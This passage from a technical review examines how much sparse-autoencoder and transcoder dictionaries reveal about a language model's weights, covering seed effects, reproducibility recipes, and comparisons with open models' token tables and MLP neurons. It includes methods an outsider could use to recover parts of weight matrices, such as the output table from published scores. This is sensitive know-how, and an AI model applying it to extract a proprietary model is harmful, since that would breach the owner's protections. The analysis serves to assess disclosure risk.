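| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| | Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| | Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
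| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| | Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.268 | 0.709 | 0.486 |
| | Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The uniform frozen decoder's random directions reveal only the model's width, but the autoencoder still explains 43% of the variance on Gemma and 27% on Llama because its encoder learns which directions to combine for each activation. The encoder for Gemma has 73,728 vectors of 2,304 numbers each, or about 170 million numbers in all. An owner could safely publish these decoder directions alone, but publishing the encoder with them might not be safe.

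The 73,728 covariance directions in 2,304 dimensions are enough to estimate the shape of the covariance matrix fairly well. With a frozen encoder, the detectors are random but the decoder directions depend on the activations, which is the reverse of the frozen decoder.

A soft-frozen decoder sounds almost as harmless as a frozen one, but it can store a good deal. At the limit, a direction has the form

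$$u = 0.8\,u_0 + 0.6\,v$$

where $u_0$ is its starting value and $v$ is any direction at right angles to $u_0$. For Gemma, that leaves $v$ free to point anywhere in 2,303 dimensions. Compared with letting $u$ point anywhere, the restriction removes about

$$2303\times\log_2\frac{1}{0.6}\approx 1{,}700\ \text{bits}$$

per direction, or 0.74 bits for each stored number. At 16 bits per number, this is less than 5% of the file. Someone who knows the seed can also compute $u_0$, subtract it and read off $v$.

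Keeping the seed secret makes this harder but doesn't remove the information. Training could move the latent towards a weight vector at right angles to $u_0$ until the two had a similarity of 0.6. Among 73,728 uniform random directions, the closest to that weight vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.09, so anyone comparing the dictionary with the weights could not mistake a similarity of 0.6 for chance.

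Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that an arbitrary direction has a less than $10^{-315}$ chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, so a soft-frozen decoder almost certainly can't contain an exact copy of a given feature. But a dictionary can carry information about a model without exact copies.

Small movements evidently matter. When the researchers raised the required similarity on Gemma to 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the autoencoder still explained 69% of the variance, compared with 43% for fixed uniform directions. The probing and editing scores are much less informative. On Llama, for example, all five editing scores lie between 0.486 and 0.533.

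### Starting values that survive training

Ordinary dictionaries may also stay close to their starting values for much of training. In one JumpReLU run without freezing, explained variance reached 0.82 after 10% of training, close to its final 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues found that many decoder directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting values.

Starting two dictionaries from the same directions can make them look related when they are not. Suppose two latents start from the same direction, move away from it in unrelated directions, and each end with a similarity of 0.8 to it. Their similarity to each other is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if they come from different layers or models. With independent starting directions, it would be near zero.

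Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all its dictionaries started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped *Mechanistic Permutability* match latents between layers of Gemma 2. It is unclear how much of the starting values remains in Gemma Scope, since those dictionaries trained for far longer than the JumpReLU run. Anyone comparing two Gemma Scope dictionaries would need a control with different seeds.

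Shared starting values can also make a method look more stable than it is. Archetypal autoencoders, which build their directions from examples in the data, had a reputation for giving the same dictionary on every run. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, attribute this consistency to the runs starting from the same directions, which were set by a shared clustering result.

### Training text, training time and dictionary size

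The seed experiments by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues held the text fixed, including its order. Dictionaries trained on different text would probably agree less. One possible reason is that most of the methods learned only the common directions in the artificial data, and the text determines which directions are common. A dictionary trained on computer code may therefore have many latents for programming syntax and few for poetry, whatever the weights are.

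There is less direct evidence about the effect of training text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite *FaithfulSAE* (2025), which reports that dictionaries agree more across seeds when they are trained on text the model itself wrote. This may be because outside text contains material the model handles poorly. But a model's owner might not want to use the model's own text, since it can contain information about the model's later layers.

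Longer training makes dictionaries more reproducible up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, so more training would probably not remove the seed's influence.

The effect of dictionary size is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries for Pythia 160M. Gerasimov and colleagues increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents for several models. The share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

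A larger dictionary can contain more reproducible latents even when they make up a smaller share of it. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the stable share fell from 56% to 48% with the larger dictionary, while the number of stable latents rose from about 9,200 to 31,600. The number more than doubled even at layer 7 of Pythia, where the instability was worst. The extra latents in a large dictionary are therefore not necessarily mostly noise.

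### Making dictionaries reproducible

Several papers from 2026 change the training recipe so that different seeds give similar dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two autoencoders must have nearly the same dictionary, up to order and sign, under four main conditions:

- Both reconstruct practically every activation with a very small error.
- The latents appear in varied combinations, so that no two always fire together.
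- The strengths of the latents in each combination vary freely enough.
- Directions that are active on either of two tokens are close to being at right angles to one another.

The last condition says that, for any strengths $z$ of those latents,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\,z\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

with a small $\delta$. It rules out two latents with almost the same direction, for example, because giving them opposite strengths would produce a vector close to zero. The original condition on strengths was too weak, and the researchers replaced it after finding the error while formalizing the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

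The paper then modifies a TopK autoencoder in three steps. It first allows negative strengths, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. Next, it adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the condition above. Finally, it replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer five times. The table shows the average similarity between matched decoder directions from different seeds, for artificial data with 4,096 independently drawn directions and for Pythia 160M:

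| Recipe | Artificial data | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.813 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.935 | 0.873 |
| With the added penalty | 0.933 | 0.858 |
| With the five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.797 |

The full recipe works almost perfectly on the artificial data but slightly worse than ordinary TopK on Pythia. The five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that the remaining problem is training, which reaches different solutions from different starting points. Real activations may also fail to meet the theorem's conditions, since even the best of these autoencoders leaves a substantial error.

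A simpler approach is to penalise large weights in the autoencoder. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried this in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, using TopK dictionaries on Pythia 70M. The share of surviving latents common to different seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty also left about 90% of all latents dead. With 40 active per token, 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 latents might do as well.

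Brzozowski and Chung instead require the dot product of each latent's encoder vector and decoder direction to equal 1. In their tests on Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries more similar across seeds and left almost no dead latents. The constraint also makes the formula given earlier for recovering the lengths of embeddings fail, but a dictionary trained this way at the embedding output could still reveal the embeddings' directions.

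A recipe that reduces the seed's influence makes $H(D\mid W)$ smaller, so a larger share of the information in the dictionary can be about the model, which is a drawback for the model's owner. Activation statistics need a separate check even when the dictionary is reproducible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well while activating different latents, so latent strengths, firing frequencies and co-activation tables can depend on the seed even when the decoder directions do not.

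## Published dictionaries compared with the weights of open models

Anyone can download the weights of an open model along with a dictionary for it and measure how much the two have in common. Such comparisons have found overlap with the model's token tables and with individual MLP neurons. But most of them use the weights to find the overlap, which someone with only the dictionary could not do.

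### Projecting latents onto the model's matrices

The broadest comparison is by Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They took dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and multiplied each latent's vectors by four of the model's own matrices:

| Part of the latent | Matrix from the model | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vector | Embedding table | Which input tokens turn the latent on |
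| Decoder direction | Output table | Which next tokens the latent promotes |
| Decoder direction | Query matrix of a head in the next layer | How the latent changes what a token looks for |
| Decoder direction | Key matrix of a head in the next layer | How the latent changes the attention a token attracts |

Decoder directions first go through the normalization that the model applies before the matrix in question.

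Many of the results are easy to interpret. For one latent at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the ten tokens with the highest output scores include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". For another, they are mostly words for "your" in several languages.

Liu and Deng classified a latent as semantic if it passed three tests: its top ten tokens had similar spellings, those tokens had similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. They set each cutoff at the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then applied the same cutoffs to every layer. On the output side, an average of 24.0% of latents passed all three tests in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B.

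These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. At the reference layer, half of the latents pass each test by construction, so the share that passes all three can't exceed 50%, and it would be 12.5% if the tests were independent. The pattern across layers is more robust. The ranking of layers by output-side pass rate hardly changed when Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A language model's judgments of the token lists, made without seeing the labels, also closely matched the classification.

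In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end, with a similar U-shape on the input side. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output-side pass rate starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer, while the input-side rate starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the network.

The likely reason is that Gemma 2 uses the same table to embed tokens and to score them, while Llama 3.1 8B uses two separate tables. In early layers, the residual stream still contains much of the current token's embedding. A Gemma latent that detects "ice" in those layers will therefore also get a high output score for "ice". In Llama, a latent like this matches "ice" only in the embedding table. However, Gemma and Llama also differ in other ways, and three models from two families aren't enough to rule out other explanations.

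The attention scores also reflect the architecture. For latent $i$ as a query and latent $j$ as a key, Liu and Deng computed

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q\,\tilde u_i)\cdot(W_K\,\tilde u_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $\tilde u$ is a decoder direction after normalization and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's query vectors. They then converted the scores into attention shares and looked for specialists, such as latents that give over 95% of their attention in some head to just ten others. In Gemma 2, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Llama doesn't alternate in this way and has no such rhythm.

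### The ablation checks

Liu and Deng tested the predictions by switching latents off while the model ran. For 100 semantic latents in each tested layer, they measured how much the score of the latent's top token changed. They compared this with the effect of switching off a non-semantic latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 logits for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 logits for the comparison latents.

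This result partly follows from the model's architecture. The residual connection carries each latent's contribution directly to the output table, so a direction that scores highly for "ice" should raise the score of "ice" unless later layers cancel it, and the experiment shows that they usually don't.

The tests also supported the attention predictions. Removing a latent that specialised as a query changed its head's attention far more than removing a matched latent did, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161. For latents that specialised as keys, the ratios were between 9 and 37.

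### What an outsider could compute

Computing any of these scores requires the model's weights. In Gemma 2 9B, the decoder direction for "ice" is a list of 3,584 numbers, and nothing in that list links it to "ice" until someone multiplies it by the output table. The comparison therefore shows that the dictionary and the weights share structure, but it doesn't provide a way to derive one from the other.

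Publishing the scores would change this. Ignoring normalization for a moment, suppose that a model has width 2 and that two latents have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If their output scores for "cold" are 3 and −1, then the row for "cold" in the output table must be (3, −1). In general, let the columns of $N$ be $d$ linearly independent decoder directions after normalization, and let $L$ contain their scores for every token. Then

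$$L = U N \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = L N^{-1}$$

For Gemma 2 9B, complete scores for 3,584 suitable latents would determine the whole output table, with the final normalization's gains absorbed into it. A complete table of $s_{ij}$ for the same number of latents would also determine the head's query–key product. Lists of each latent's top ten tokens reveal much less, though they come from the same calculation as the complete scores.

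An outsider could still learn something about the architecture from the depth patterns. With top-token lists for both sides of each latent, they could run the spelling test without any weights. Similar results for the two sides at every depth would mean the model probably uses one token table for both purposes, as Gemma 2 does, while opposite trends would mean it probably has two. For a model with two tables, a single layer's results would also suggest roughly how deep the layer is. None of this is possible with the bare dictionary and no token lists, because the directions have no labels.

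### Decoder directions and neuron output vectors

A dictionary of MLP outputs can be compared directly with the neuron output vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski appear to have made the only such measurement on an ordinary language model, which produced the 4.39% figure given earlier. They trained two TopK autoencoders with different seeds on the MLP outputs at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Each had 262,144 latents, with 64 active per token. They counted a latent as a match if its encoder vector and decoder direction both had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5 with the same neuron's output vector.

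A similarity of 0.5 is a loose threshold for calling a direction a copy of a neuron's output vector, since the direction captures only a quarter of the vector's squared length. But these matches can't be accidental, because the best match between a random direction and the layer's 10,240 neurons would typically have a similarity of about 0.08.

The 4.39% amounts to about 11,500 latents, which produced 19% of all latent activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report how many different neurons these latents matched. In a published transcoder for the same layer, most matched neurons had about two latents, one for positive and one for negative activations. If the same is true of this dictionary, it contains rough directions for around half of the layer's neurons.

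An outsider can use the second autoencoder to find these directions without the weights. Of the latents that matched a neuron, 83% reappeared in the other dictionary with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both the encoder and decoder sides, compared with only 1.2% of the other latents. Keeping only the recurring latents would leave the outsider with about 12,600 directions, 76% of which would be neuron matches. Firing frequencies would also help, since the median frequency of matched latents was 14 times that of the others.

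This is the strongest evidence so far that a dictionary can expose part of a weight matrix. The vectors' missing order and lengths wouldn't matter, because both are symmetries. But the recovered directions are approximate, and the result covers one layer in the second half of one model. The filter may also depend on TopK, whereas Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 use JumpReLU. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained JumpReLU transcoders of the same size on this layer, about 67,000 latents recurred across seeds, but only about 13,000 matched neurons.

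### Low reconstruction error without matching directions

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the directions match. In the small language model with eight active neurons per token described earlier, Korznikov and colleagues found that the autoencoder left 3.8% of the variation unexplained. Suppose that each latent stood for one neuron and that the whole error came from slightly wrong directions, independent across neurons. A similarity of $c$ would then leave a share $1-c^2$ unexplained, so

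$$c=\sqrt{1-0.038}\approx 0.98$$

The measured average was 0.465, so the autoencoder must have rebuilt many outputs from different combinations of directions. Rare neurons could also explain part of the gap, because they count as much as common ones in the average similarity but contribute little to the error.

Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues supports the same point. They trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, which has 8,192. The copy was far too narrow to contain the original neurons, but its outputs had an error of only 7.8%. Each of its neurons was a mixture of original neurons, and roughly 150 of them accounted for 80% of the mixture.

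A high reconstruction error limits how well a dictionary can match the model's neurons. Suppose the 10,240 neurons at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B are uncorrelated and contribute equally to the variance of the output. A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance could then leave out 2,048 of them. Real neurons contribute very unequally, so a dictionary could leave out many more of the weak ones. An outsider should therefore expect to find mostly the neurons that fire often and strongly.

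Open models would allow a much fuller test. Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 include MLP-output dictionaries for many layers, but nobody appears to have published this comparison for them. For each neuron, researchers could find the most similar decoder direction and plot the similarity against the neuron's share of the output variance. They would first have to account for Gemma's learned gains after the MLP, which stretch the output vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, the best match among 16,384 uniform random directions would have a similarity of about 0.07. A better control would use random directions with the same covariance as the MLP outputs, because neurons and latents could both tend to align with the directions in which the outputs vary most. Repeating the test for dictionaries of different widths and sparsity levels would show whether higher explained variance brings closer matches.

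### Neurons with one main job

An autoencoder is more likely to find neuron output vectors if only a few neurons are active at a time and they don't fire in fixed groups. Several studies from October and November 2026 suggest that neurons are more orderly than most researchers believed.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

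In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a narrower claim. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to seemingly unrelated inputs but promotes the same output, "John", both when the text calls for the name of the password cracker John the Ripper and when it calls for the name of a Gospel writer.

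These findings are about meaning, but an autoencoder's loss depends only on vectors. A neuron with one clear function could be active on most tokens. Neurons with related functions could also fire together, and an autoencoder would then tend to merge them into a single latent. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. That suggests that some related neurons fire together, which would make their output vectors harder to separate.

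Direct measurements of sparsity are more relevant. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

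The results are less favourable for large dense models, which use every neuron on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% increase. As Gemma 3 models get larger, the share of neurons they need falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token across all layers rises from about 14,000 to 286,000.

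The uniqueness theorems discussed earlier require the number of active directions to be at most half the width of the activation. In Gemma 3 27B, 286,000 neurons over 62 layers is about 4,600 per layer, well above the limit of 2,688. For the mixture-of-experts model, inneratom-ai found that 12% of the active neurons, or roughly 550 per layer, are enough when all of them are ranked together. If this model's stream has 2,048 entries, like that of the earlier Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the limit is 1,024 and the model meets the condition.

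A neuron that hardly affects the loss may still affect the MLP's output vector, which the autoencoder has to rebuild. Weak activations act as noise for the autoencoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in several models and trained a single linear map to correct the output. In Gemma 3 4B, the corrected model's predictions were closer to the original than those of a model with transcoders, but its MLP outputs had much larger errors.

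Shabalin and Piotrowski show a neuron whose activations are sharply peaked at zero with a few very large values, far from a bell curve. If most neurons are like this, the complete ambiguity under rotation that arises with bell-curve activity doesn't apply, even when many neurons are active. The 2026 findings therefore make it more plausible that autoencoders can recover strongly active neurons, especially in mixture-of-experts models, but they give little reason to expect a complete copy of $W_{\text{out}}$.

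### Transcoders

Transcoders contain much more of the MLP's weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders of several widths on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. For each neuron, they checked whether any decoder direction matched its output vector. The table gives the percentage of neurons with a match at three levels of similarity:

| Latents | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 | At least 0.9 |
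|---|---|---|---|
| About 33,000 | 86.0% | 78.3% | 55.9% |
| About 131,000 | 94.1% | 89.9% | 78.1% |
| About 262,000 | 96.4% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| About 1 million | 96.7% | 93.0% | 84.6% |

With 262,000 latents, the file therefore contains a close copy of the output direction of most neurons in the layer. These copies are a small part of the file, so an outsider would still have to pick them out, but checking which latents recur across seeds and how often they fire would help here as well. Published transcoders show similar overlap. In one for a layer about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, 37% of latents matched a neuron on both the encoder and decoder sides, and these latents accounted for 83% of activations. Matches were much less common in the early layers of most models.

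The input weights are exposed too. When a gated neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to $w_{\text{in}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ if its activation is positive and to $w_{\text{in}}-w_{\text{gate}}$ if it is negative. A transcoder often has a separate latent for each. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{gate}}$ are nearly at right angles, which means that their sum and difference have almost the same length. If $p$ and $m$ are the two latents' encoder vectors, scaled to length one, then

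$$p+m \propto w_{\text{in}},\qquad p-m \propto w_{\text{gate}}$$

An outsider could recognise the pair because their decoder vectors point in opposite directions. Nobody appears to have tried this. Errors in the encoder vectors would carry over into the result, but it could provide good starting values for rebuilding the MLP.

Starting values can increase the overlap further. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest starting a transcoder's encoder vectors at the neurons' input directions, which speeds up training. After training, 92% of the latents still had an encoder similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% when training began from random values. Starting from the neurons' directions is a poor choice for an owner who plans to release the transcoder, because it copies the neurons' input weights into the file before training begins.

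### Weight decomposition

Some interpretability methods skip activations as a target and decompose the weights themselves. They typically write a matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W=\sum_c a_c\,b_c^\top$$

and look for parts of which only a few matter on any given token. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reports that one such method, VPD, finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. Linsefors takes this as one reason to believe that MLPs don't squeeze extra features into their neurons, which would fit the overlap between neurons and transcoder latents.

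The parts of a full decomposition add up to the weight matrix, or something very close to it. Releasing the decomposition is therefore almost the same as releasing the weights, even if it contains few numbers.
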